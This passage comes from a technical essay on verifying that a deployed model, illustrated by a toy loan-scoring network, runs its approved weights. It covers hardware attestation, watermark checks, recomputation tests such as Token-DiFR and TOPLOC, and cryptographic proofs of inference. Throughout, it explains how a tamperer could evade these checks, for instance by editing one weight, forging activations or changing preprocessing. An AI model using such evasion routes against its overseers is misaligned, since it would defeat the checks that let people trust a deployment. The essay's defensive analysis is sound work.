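The overhead seems acceptable for a loan server that starts once and runs for weeks. dm-verity is also well tested, because Android phones have used it since 2013 to check their system software.

However, Modelwrap protects only what is in the disk image. Some programs can quantise weights while loading them, and an operator could turn on that option without changing the image. The lender should put the threshold, the prompt and the program's start-up options in the image or in another file that measured boot covers. Anyone can check a public model by packaging it again and comparing roots, but customers of a private model can see only whether the root has changed since last time.

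Encryption can also tie weights to an attestation. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the model provider ships encrypted weights, and a separate service releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. This works well for keeping weights secret. To guard against tampering, the lender would also need to check a hash of the decrypted weights, because ordinary disk encryption doesn't reliably reveal altered data, and an old version of the model encrypted with the same key would still decrypt.

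### Attesting a conversion, a test or an answer

An attestation report has a field that software inside the TEE can fill in. A program can hash its inputs and outputs and put the hashes there, so the hardware's signature covers them along with the measurements. This makes it possible to attest that a particular model produced a particular result.

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the loan model passed a fairness test. The auditor doesn't want to reveal the test cases, in case the lender trains the model to pass them, and the lender doesn't want to reveal the model's weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both sides send their material, encrypted, into a TEE. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a transparency log. The statement contains the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test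 data. When customers later use the model, a TEE checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It then attaches a statement to every answer, linking the model, the question, the answer and the test score.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These had no GPU, so it generated only 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) per second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU server. At the paper's own prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, nearly 50 times as much. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside any enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to about five times.

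Limited memory also forced them to quantise the model to 4 bits per weight. The quantised model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the unquantised model. Their design lets a provider test the small version and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the small version came from the full one. This isn't good enough for a lender, because the two versions could still decide some applications differently.

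Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, moved the idea to faster hardware, an Intel TDX processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and extended it to more operations. Their system can attest to a model's training, its quantisation from another model, its score on a test set, or an answer it gave. For each request, the confidential virtual machine hashes all inputs and outputs, and the processor signs those hashes together with the name of the operation and a fresh challenge from the requester. The evidence also includes the GPU's own attestation, so a verifier would notice if the host had supplied an ordinary GPU.

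A test set that stays on an untrusted disk needs extra care, since someone could change it after the machine has hashed it. PAL\*M hashes each record at the moment it reads it and multiplies the results modulo a large prime:

dataset value = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × h(record 3, 3) × …

The program can read the records in any order and get the same product, but swapping two records changes the product because each hash includes the record's number. Hashing this way takes a little over 2 milliseconds per record.

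The more work a machine does after hashing the model, the smaller the share of its time that attestation takes. Attesting a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B raised the time from 14.5 seconds to 43.3, and nearly all of the increase was spent hashing the 15 GB model. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227, about the same increase, because the machine hashed the model only once. Running MMLU took 7.9 minutes instead of 7.7 with the test set in protected memory, and 8.8 instead of 7.8 with it on disk. A lender could hash the model once a day and reuse the result for every application, provided that nothing changes the copy in memory.

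Attested quantisation could help with the converted models that Liu and Tsai found hard to reproduce. Instead of repeating the conversion to try to get an identical file, a user could check a signed statement that a known program in a TEE made the copy from the developer's original. Rebuilding is the stronger check where it works, because it doesn't require the user to trust anybody's hardware, while attestation requires trust in the TEE. Neither method helps with the many published copies whose makers never recorded the build settings, because rebuilding needs those settings and attestation needs the original conversion to have run in a TEE.

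### Models on phones and other devices

Cloud servers have TEEs large enough for a whole model, but phones don't. The protected area of a typical phone processor holds 10 to 32 MB, while even a small language model takes up hundreds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, designed a way for a device maker to check a pre-installed model a few layers at a time, in case a reseller has replaced it. (A layer is one of the stages of calculation that data passes through in a neural network.)

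Before shipping the device, the maker adjusts the weights slightly to hide a watermark in each layer. When a layer processes secret inputs, multiplying its output by a secret matrix gives a secret string of about 20 bits. Every 100 tokens while the model runs, the TEE picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory and checks their watermarks. If even one bit is wrong, the model is stopped.

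In tests on six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, every watermarked layer passed and every layer without a watermark failed. The checks made the models 8–9% slower on average, whereas running the whole model inside the TEE, a piece at a time, made them 470–630% slower. The watermarks had almost no effect on answer quality.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained 4 of the 32 layers in one model, and all four then failed. But the TEE checks only some of the layers each time, so a tamperer may be lucky. If a model has L layers, a tamperer has changed t of them, and the TEE checks k, then

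chance of escaping one check = C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 32 layers, 4 of them changed and 4 checked, the chance is 57%. A response of 1,000 tokens involves ten checks, and the chance of escaping them all is 0.57 to the tenth power, or less than 0.4%.

A more careful tamperer would change only one layer. By the same formula, he would have an 87.5% chance of escaping each check and a 26% chance of escaping all ten. He might do better still by changing a single weight, as in our −3 example, because such a small edit may leave all 20 bits unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested retrained layers, not small edits, and compared their method only with running the whole model in the TEE. The method already copies layers into protected memory, so hashing them there would catch any change to the layers it checks. Hashes are therefore the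 better choice for a lender, while watermarks suit a phone maker that wants to keep other people's models off its devices.

The design also requires the phone's operating system to be trustworthy, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP don't require a trustworthy host. Someone who takes over the phone's operating system may be able to defeat the design.

### What a customer of a commercial service can see

Cohere's guide *Verifying Your Deployment* explains its attestation reports in unusual detail. These are the main items for a service on AMD processors:

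| Item | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Approved firmware started the virtual machine | Whether that firmware has a flaw |
| Kernel, command line and disk root | The approved operating system started | Later changes in memory |
| Container policy | Only listed programs may run | Whether those programs behave well |
| GPU result | A genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware | Which weights the GPU holds |
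| Policy hash | Which list of expected values the checker used | Whether the list deserves trust |

Cohere's app also shows a green shield beside each protected model, with the results behind it. Cohere warns customers not to treat this display as proof, because it isn't tied to their own connection. The check that matters runs on the customer's computer before each session. With every response, Cohere also supplies a certificate that the customer's software can verify.

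Cohere produces the list of expected values, signs each release through Sigstore, and publishes it. Cohere could still publish a bad list, but it couldn't give one customer a different list without leaving a public record. Cohere says its code is open source and builds reproducibly, so a determined customer, or an auditor working for several, could check the measurements from scratch. Few customers will do this themselves, so I think the public record is the more useful protection for most of them.

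The measured components named in Cohere's two guides are the firmware, the kernel, the inference workload and the container policy. Neither guide lists the weights. A customer who wants to know which weights are running should ask whether the measured workload includes a hash of the weights, and where to find the expected value.

### What attestation takes on trust

Every attestation depends on the chip's manufacturer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that the signing key must never leak and the hardware must measure correctly, or an attacker could forge the whole report. A customer can't check either condition. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But a single broken TEE could then leak the weights or the test data.

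The software supplier is another weak point. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that confidential computing does not protect against, including a malicious system image from the model provider, flaws in the program that runs the model, and a corrupt administrator of the attestation service. If the supplier builds an image with −1 in it and publishes the matching measurements, the attestation will pass. To catch this, the lender has to compare the model root in the attestation with the root of the model it approved, not with the one the supplier currently lists.

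Old firmware can undermine an otherwise correct report. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in AMD's technology that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports, and AMD listed firmware updates to fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Attestation reports include the firmware's security version, so a verifier can reject machines without the update. Cohere sets a minimum version on AMD processors, but its service only warns about outdated firmware on Intel processors. A lender should treat outdated Intel firmware as a failure unless somebody has read Intel's security notices and decided that the missing updates don't matter.

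An attestation may also come from a different machine than the one that receives the customer's data, because it shows which software a machine is running but not where the machine is or who owns it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that this problem affects several real systems, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

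Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat Intel's and AMD's TEEs, and both companies replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks, as The Hacker News (2025) and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* report. The lender therefore still has to trust whoever controls physical access to the server. Such trust is reasonable with a large cloud company, which has guards and a reputation to lose, but much less so if the suspected tamperer owns the server.

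Changes in memory after loading are the hardest to detect. A nonce proves that the signature is new, but the registers still record what the machine loaded, perhaps weeks ago. Cohere writes that its checks reflect the environment's current state, but only the signature is current, and the checks don't cover every byte in memory. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the program that runs the model and overwrites −3 with −1, the next attestation will look the same as the last. Researchers have also induced memory errors in NVIDIA GPUs that made AI models less accurate, and NVIDIA responded by recommending error correction, according to The Hacker News' *GPUHammer* (2025). Researchers later got past the error correction, and NVIDIA issued a new notice in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

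Restarting the server regularly helps a little, because it reloads the weights through dm-verity, but it also erases evidence of any tampering and does not reverse decisions made before the restart.

### How ready the technology is

Attesting the software on a machine is ready for ordinary use. The large cloud companies rent out confidential virtual machines, and Intel supports combined attestation with two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Complete services built on these parts are newer. *OTRO* (2026) describes Meta, Microsoft and Google as still assembling theirs, and Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists Model Vault Encrypted as in beta. Gekker and colleagues also note that there is no common standard for checking TEEs from different manufacturers, so each customer has to combine AMD's or Intel's evidence with NVIDIA's.

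Attesting the weights is less common. Tinfoil says it has seen no other provider offer a guarantee like the one from its product Modelwrap, though as the vendor it has an interest in saying so. The components are free, and a lender with a competent engineer could assemble them on servers it rents. AttestLLM, PAL\*M and Attestable Audits are research prototypes, still too early for a lender to rely on.

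Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers to attack, and would accept only a few kinds of request. It is mainly meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing weights, but it would also help against tampering, because the device could write the weights to memory only once. Nobody could then change a weight from −3 to −1 after loading.

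Nobody can buy such a module yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to 4 years for the tamper-resistant casing alone and expect the complete device to take several years. They want it to slow models down by less than 10%, which no one has yet demonstrated. Until the module is available, a lender worried about changes in memory has to check the machine's answers.

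## Checking that an output came from the approved model: recomputation and cryptographic proofs

Checking the answers can reveal changes in memory that attestation misses. If the server approves the applicant at (0.8, 0.8) with a score of +0.2, anyone who has the approved model can recompute her score and get −0.6. The scores won't match whether the tamperer changed the weight file, the copy in memory or the code.

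The lender can recompute every decision of the two-unit loan model on a second machine that the tamperer can't reach. This gets expensive with a large language model, because the second machine needs its own GPUs. The cheapest alternative is to recompute only a sample of the answers. A checker who lacks the weights or the hardware can instead ask the server to reveal randomly chosen parts of its calculation. The strongest guarantee comes from a mathematical proof that the server did the whole calculation correctly.

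### Recomputing a sample

If a share f of the answers is wrong and the checker recomputes n of them at random, then

chance of missing every wrong answer = (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the answers are wrong, 300 checks will miss them all only about 5% of the time. Sampling therefore works well against a supplier who has switched to a cheaper model, because that affects many answers, but badly against the tamperer who favours a single account at the bank. If he changes one decision and the bank rechecks 1% of its decisions, there is a 99% chance that the bank will miss the change. A bank worried about such changes could recompute its decision on every large loan and sample the rest.

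The server must not know in advance which answers the checker will pick. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how this worked for a language model whose developers used computers they didn't trust. Validators checked randomly chosen batches of answers, rewarding the valid ones and penalising the invalid ones. Since any batch might be checked, the computers' owners had a reason to be honest about all of them.

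The checker also needs the original inputs. If the lender keeps them, the checker can use the input hashes in the lender's decision log to test whether anyone has swapped them since.

### Why the same model can give different answers

Computers store most weights and intermediate results as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

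A GPU splits a long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The same sum can therefore come out slightly different depending on how busy the server is. If two possible next words in a customer's answer are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

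The company Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem to batch size in September 2025. It ran one prompt 1,000 times through a model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most likely next token. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes the lab's warning that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

The lab's solution, batch-invariant computation, adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this produced 1,000 identical answers from a smaller model, with an overhead of about 61.5%, which LMSYS later cut to about 34%. Other measurements vary widely:

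- *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing identical results could cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower method.
- *CoRun* (2026) measured matrix multiplications up to 36 times slower, and proposes padding batches to a standard shape so that the server can keep using its fast code.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its own language model, describes batch-invariant text generation with negligible overhead.

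DeepSeek's result suggests that the overhead depends mainly on how much work engineers put into the code. But controlling the batch size may not be enough. *Vosti* (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, and still found differences when it varied things such as whether the server read a long prompt in one piece or several. Vosti's own system passed all 5,488 bit-for-bit comparisons.

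Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the server's code unchanged and records the batch size instead. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of GPU, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs, regardless of what the other requests in the batch contained. The exceptions were some quantised models whose code let parallel parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

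Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the results of four types of NVIDIA GPU, so a checker may not need the same hardware as the server. A checker who knows the batch size and the setup can treat a single wrong bit as evidence that the server did something it didn't report.

This seems the best method for a lender that runs its own language model, because the lender controls the setup and can log one more number with each decision. A supplier with several kinds of GPU and frequent software updates may be unwilling to report that much detail. If it doesn't, the checker has to distinguish differences caused by tampering from those caused by rounding.

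### Testing answers that don't match exactly

A language model gives each possible next token a score. The program running the model usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number, called a seed, determines all of the noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the seed in a test called Token-DiFR. If the server and the checker use the same seed, they add the same noise, so they should nearly always pick the same token.

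1. The server generates an answer with an agreed seed.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the complete answer into her trusted copy of the model. The model can process all the tokens at once, which is faster than generating them one by one.
3. At each position, she adds the noise and finds the token with the highest total.
4. She subtracts the total of the token the server picked. If both picked the same token, the difference is zero.
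5. She caps very large differences, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with results from machines she knows to be honest.

Suppose her totals are 7.31 for "refused" and 7.30 for "approved", and the server wrote "approved". Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01. If the total for "approved" were 3.30, rounding could not explain the difference.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of honest servers, over 98% of tokens matched when recomputed. They measured detection with a score called AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and counted only thresholds that wrongly flagged at most 1% of honest batches. Token-DiFR detected a model quantised to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation with fewer digits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

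Sharing the seed makes the test much harder to fool. Without the seed, the checker could still measure how likely the answer was under the approved model, but Karvonen and colleagues fooled that simpler test by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how much noise the program adds. The simpler test then did almost no better than guessing at detecting the quantised model, while Token-DiFR could still detect it.

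Token-DiFR worked less well when honest servers used different types of GPU. For one of the three models tested, it missed a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and a bug that made the program choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Using the same hardware and software as the server solved this.

Averaging can miss tampering with a single decision, because one forged "approved" among 5,000 unaltered tokens barely changes the average. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large differences helped catch rare bugs. A lender should likewise investigate any large difference on the token that states the decision.

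*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its choice of words. These values, called activations, are the outputs of the network's units, like h1 and h2 in the loan model. Every 32 tokens, the server packs the 128 largest activations from the last layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. It uses the largest activations because rounding affects them less than small ones.

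The checker runs the prompt and answer through her own copy of the model and compares the 128 values. She rejects the answer if more than 38 of them differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much. In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest servers produced at most 28 exponent mismatches, even with different GPUs and software. Adding a secret instruction to the prompt, such as to always praise tacos, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method therefore accepted every honest answer in these tests and rejected every answer made with a changed prompt or model.

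Those were fairly large changes, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small edits to the prompt or slight retraining are much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues add that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect minor changes such as quantisation. Their fingerprinting method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens.

For a lender, the more serious problem is that fingerprints show only that the approved model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A tamperer could write "approved" himself, run the approved model over it, and send a genuine fingerprint. Fingerprints suit a customer who suspects the supplier of saving money with a cheaper model, because the supplier must run the expensive model to produce them. To protect decisions, the lender also needs to check how the server chose each token, as Token-DiFR does.

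### Spot-checking the calculation

All these tests require the checker to have the weights and enough hardware to run the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements by having the server reveal small parts of its calculation.

1. Before any questions arrive, a trusted party publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the approved weights.
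2. The server answers a question, builds another Merkle tree over all the activations, and sends its root with the answer. It can no longer change the activations without breaking the match with the root.
3. The checker sends a random number, which selects a path through the network. The path starts at an output unit and runs back to the input, through one randomly chosen unit per layer.
4. For each unit on the path, the server reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them, with the hashes that tie them all to the two roots.
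5. The checker recalculates each unit on the path and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

Suppose the tampered loan server reports a score of +0.2 for the applicant at (0.8, 0.8), with h1 and h2 both at 0.4. The checker uses the approved weight of −3, gets −0.6, and rejects the score. A more careful tamperer could claim that h2 was 0.133, and the score would pass because 2·0.4 − 3·0.133 − 0.2 is about +0.2. But the path then continues to h1 or h2 at random. If it reaches h2, which happens half the time, the checker finds that ReLU(0.8 − 0.4) is 0.4 and detects the false value.

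The time savings are large. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its activations, and the checker took 12.44 milliseconds to verify a proof of about 3.4 MB. On the same machine, the older system zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof. That proof was smaller, at 183 kB, but took 2.36 seconds to verify.

The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. It depends on trace separation, the statistical assumption that if two models give very different answers to a question, their activations also differ widely. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the method detects a substitute model if this assumption holds and random paths reliably find the differences. The chance of error is at most the chance that separation fails plus the chance that the path test misses the differences.

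Their experiments support the assumption for clearly different models. On all 176,100 paths they tried, an image classifier trained on dogs and cats differed measurably from one trained on dogs and squirrels. The chat version of Llama-2-7B differed from the original at every layer, most strongly in the last ones. They also tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used in training, but the forged values didn't come close to the genuine ones in any of about 3.5 million path tests. However, these experiments measured the distance from the approved model's activations. A real checker doesn't have those and can only check that each value follows from the values before it.

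A small edit is much harder to detect this way. If a tamperer changes one weight in a wide network, only the unit that uses it will disagree with the approved weights, even though the edit also changes later values. Anchuri and colleagues show that a single path has only a 1/N chance of catching a change to one unit in a layer of N units. In a layer of 4,096 units, the checker would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. At 3.4 MB per path, that is roughly 40 GB of proofs, nearly three times the size of the model.

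For language models, Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. Their method is useful for catching a supplier who routinely serves a different model, especially if the contract includes a penalty, but it isn't a good defence against somebody who has carefully edited one weight. Each proof also reveals some of the weights, which a supplier may not accept.

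### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a refereed delegation protocol, which uses two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers agree, the client accepts their answer. If they disagree, a referee finds out which server is wrong without redoing the whole calculation.

The referee starts by asking both servers for a hash of their values halfway through the calculation. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half. Otherwise, it began in the first. She repeats this within that half until a single step is left, then computes that step herself. A calculation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds, and one with a billion takes about 30, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

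In the loan example, the two servers agree that h1 and h2 are 0.4 but report scores of −0.6 and +0.2. The referee only needs to calculate 2·0.4 − 3·0.4 − 0.2. She takes the −3 from the approved model's Merkle tree, so neither server can supply a weight of its own.

This works even when only one weight has been changed, so it is much stronger than checking random paths. But both servers must calculate in exactly the same way, or rounding differences will look like cheating. They must also be independent. If a tamperer replaces a model file that both servers load, they will give the same wrong answer and no dispute will reach the referee. A lender should therefore use two operators who each verify the signed manifest themselves.

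### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

A cryptographic proof doesn't need a second server. It is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. The simplest example is a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s.

Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a server claims that

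A = [[1,2],[3,4]]

B = [[2,0],[1,2]]

A·B = C = [[4,4],[10,9]]

The last entry is wrong, since 3·0 + 4·2 is 8. To test C without multiplying A by B, the checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares this with C times r.

With r = (0,1), B·r is (0,2) and A·(B·r) is (4,8), but C·r is (4,9). The results differ, so C is wrong. With r = (1,0), A·(B·r) and C·r are both (4,10), and the check misses the error because C·r doesn't depend on the second column of C.

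A check with one random vector of zeros and ones fails to detect any given error at most half the time. With 20 independent vectors, the chance that every check fails to detect it is at most 1 in 2^20, less than one in a million. The server must commit to C before it sees the vectors, because otherwise it could choose an error that passes every check.

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while each round of the test takes about 3n². When n is 4,096, the ordinary method takes about 68 times as many multiplications as 20 rounds of the test.

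### From a neural network to a proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that a model with a particular commitment gave a particular answer to a particular input. A supplier can therefore prove that it used the approved weights without showing them to the customer.

The proof needs exact arithmetic, so the first job is to replace the model's floating-point numbers with integers. If X1 and X2 are the applicant's income and debt in tenths, the loan model becomes

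H1 = ReLU(2·X1 − X2)

H2 = ReLU(X2 − 4)

S = H1 − 3·H2 − 2

where S is the score in tenths. For our applicant, X1 and X2 are both 8, so H1 is 8, H2 is 4 and S is −6, the same −0.6 as before.

The proof system does this arithmetic in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime p, where only the remainder after dividing by p counts. If the entries of Freivalds' vector are picked at random from all p values instead of just 0 and 1, one round misses an error with probability at most 1/p, so using a large field makes missed errors much less likely.

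Using remainders creates a new risk because −6 and 91 are equal modulo 97. A dishonest server could claim that S is 91 instead of −6, which would approve the loan, and the equation for S would still hold. To prevent this, the proof must also show that S lies in the range that real applicants can reach, here from −20 to 18. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does its arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion and includes such limits for every step.

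*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the three main tools for building the proof. The first is a commitment to the weights and intermediate values, which fixes them before the server has the random challenges.

The second is sumcheck, a method for checking long sums such as those in a matrix multiplication. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the server's reply halves the remaining problem, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. The checker starts with the model's answer and works backwards. Each layer's sumcheck turns a claim about its outputs into a claim about its inputs, which are the outputs of the layer before. She continues until she reaches the original input, which she knows, and uses the commitment to check the weights along the way.

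The third is the lookup, which handles functions such as ReLU that aren't simple sums and products. Everyone agrees in advance on a table of valid input-output pairs, such as (−1, 0) and (4, 4) for ReLU, and the server proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

The checker doesn't have to be online while the server builds the proof. The server can calculate each random challenge by hashing everything it has committed to so far, and it can't feasibly steer those challenges in its favour. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later.

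Some systems prove each layer separately. *NanoZK* (2026) links the layers with hashes so that several machines can work on the proof at once. It reports a proof size of about 6.9 kB per layer for layers up to 768 units wide, a small width for a modern language model.

### What proofs cost in late 2026

The time needed to produce a proof has fallen rapidly relative to model size. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkCNN, an early system, took 88.3 seconds to produce a proof for an image classifier with 15 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds for a language model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues still judged such proofs impractical in 2025, because repeating zkLLM's proof for each of 2,000 new tokens would take about 18 days. Several newer systems instead prove the whole text at once.

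| System and year | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2, 7 billion | 2,646 s per token | – | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | 0.34–0.47 s per token | – | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s per token | 4.4–7.9 MiB | – |
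| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | – |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen3, 30 billion | 84.7 s for 4,096 tokens | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |

Anchuri and colleagues measured the zkLLM times, and the ZKTorch figure comes from Karvonen and colleagues. Xia and colleagues collected the figures for DeepProve and Attestable. Solberg reports the figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic built, and his own figures for Sable. A dash means these sources give no figure. Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such results directly, because the systems use different hardware, security levels and input lengths. For example, DeepProve ran on ordinary processors and Sable on a GPU.

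Some recent proof systems target smaller models. Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026), in *Jolt Atlas*, test theirs on models with about 0.25 million and 125 million weights. Both are far larger than many credit-scoring models, so model size need not stop a lender from using proofs.

Solberg's proofs for the 32-billion-weight model still take 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer. At a GPU rental price of $2.50 an hour, proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. That would be trivial for a mortgage decision, but not for a chatbot answering millions of questions a day. Attestation is still much cheaper, but it requires trusting the hardware.

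Converting the model to integers also changes its behaviour. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that existing systems prove a different calculation from the one a GPU normally does. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, but the integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests. As with a quantised copy, the lender should approve the integer version as a new model and use it for its real decisions.

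Of the systems in the table, FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret but Sable doesn't. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak the weights of a private model, and he recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable can handle at most 16,000 tokens and that the company describes its results as alpha benchmarks.

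In June 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* described systems such as DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure, not a drop-in replacement for ordinary servers. Larger systems released since then have made proofs practical for important individual decisions, but running these systems still takes specialist engineers. A lender that has the weights and a trusted machine should recompute its decisions. Proofs make more sense when an applicant, a regulator or a business customer wants to check a decision and the lender won't reveal its model.

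### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the calculation named in its statement. If a tamperer alters the preprocessing code so that the model receives half our applicant's real debt, the server can still produce a valid proof that the approved model accepted her application. To catch this, the proof must start from the figures on her application and include the preprocessing. Even then, it can't show that she told the truth about her debts.

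The system prompt raises the same issue. In the Grok incident, a proof would have shown that the model processed the edited prompt correctly. A customer could have detected the edit only if the statement being proved had specified the approved prompt, for example by its hash.

A proof can also leave out settings that are applied to the model's output. If it covers the computation only up to the score, it remains valid after a tamperer lowers the decision threshold. Proof systems for language models differ in how much of this later processing they cover. According to Solberg, Sable proves how the program chose each token and why it stopped generating text. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it still accepts an answer that someone has cut short.

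The checker must also know that the commitment belongs to the approved model. Proof systems usually encode the weights in their own way, so their commitment won't match the hash in the lender's manifest. Sable's weights are public, so anyone can recompute the commitment from them. For a private model, an auditor with access to the weights has to confirm that the commitment and the hash come from the same weights, and sign a statement saying so.

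The proof software may also contain errors. The designers of FlashProve used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that their protocol is secure, but they only tested the programs that carry it out. A bug in the program that checks proofs could make it accept a false one.

A valid proof can't show that the approved model is good. If the lender approved a model trained on doctored data, the server can correctly prove that each bad decision came from that model.

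## Testing a model from outside with inputs near its decision boundary

A customer whose supplier offers no attestation or proofs can still test the model through its answers. When the model is approved, she sends it a chosen set of inputs and records its decisions. Later she sends the same inputs again. If the model is deterministic, a different decision means that something in the system has changed.

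A boundary probe is an input so close to the decision boundary that even a small change to the model flips the answer. Most inputs make poor tests because such a change leaves their answers the same. The answer depends on the whole system, so a probe can reveal an edited prompt, threshold or preprocessing step as well as an altered weight.

### Probes on both sides of the boundary

In the loan model, the weight on excess debt is −3. The table shows how much this weight must change before each of three applicants gets a different decision.

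| Income, debt | Score from the approved model | When the decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | −0.6, refused | The weight rises to −1.5 |
| 0.69, 0.6 | −0.02, refused | The weight rises to −2.9 |
| 0.71, 0.6 | +0.02, approved | The weight falls below −3.1 |

The heavily indebted applicant at (0.8, 0.8) is far from the boundary, so a tamperer could almost halve the penalty without changing her result. The decision for the probe at (0.69, 0.6) flips after the weight has moved by 0.1, one fifteenth of the change needed to flip hers.

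Testing random applicants would take far more queries than the probe, which needs only one. Raising the weight from −3 to −2.9 changes the decision for only about 0.3% of the square of possible applicants. A tester who picked points uniformly at random from the square would need about 1,460 of them for a 99% chance of hitting one whose decision had changed.

A single probe catches changes in only one direction. Suppose someone makes the lender stricter by moving the weight to −3.2. The probe at (0.69, 0.6) now scores −0.06, but the answer is still "refused", so a customer who sees only answers can't detect the change from that probe. The probe at (0.71, 0.6) drops from +0.02 to −0.02, and its answer changes to "refused". Probes therefore work best in pairs, one on each side of the boundary.

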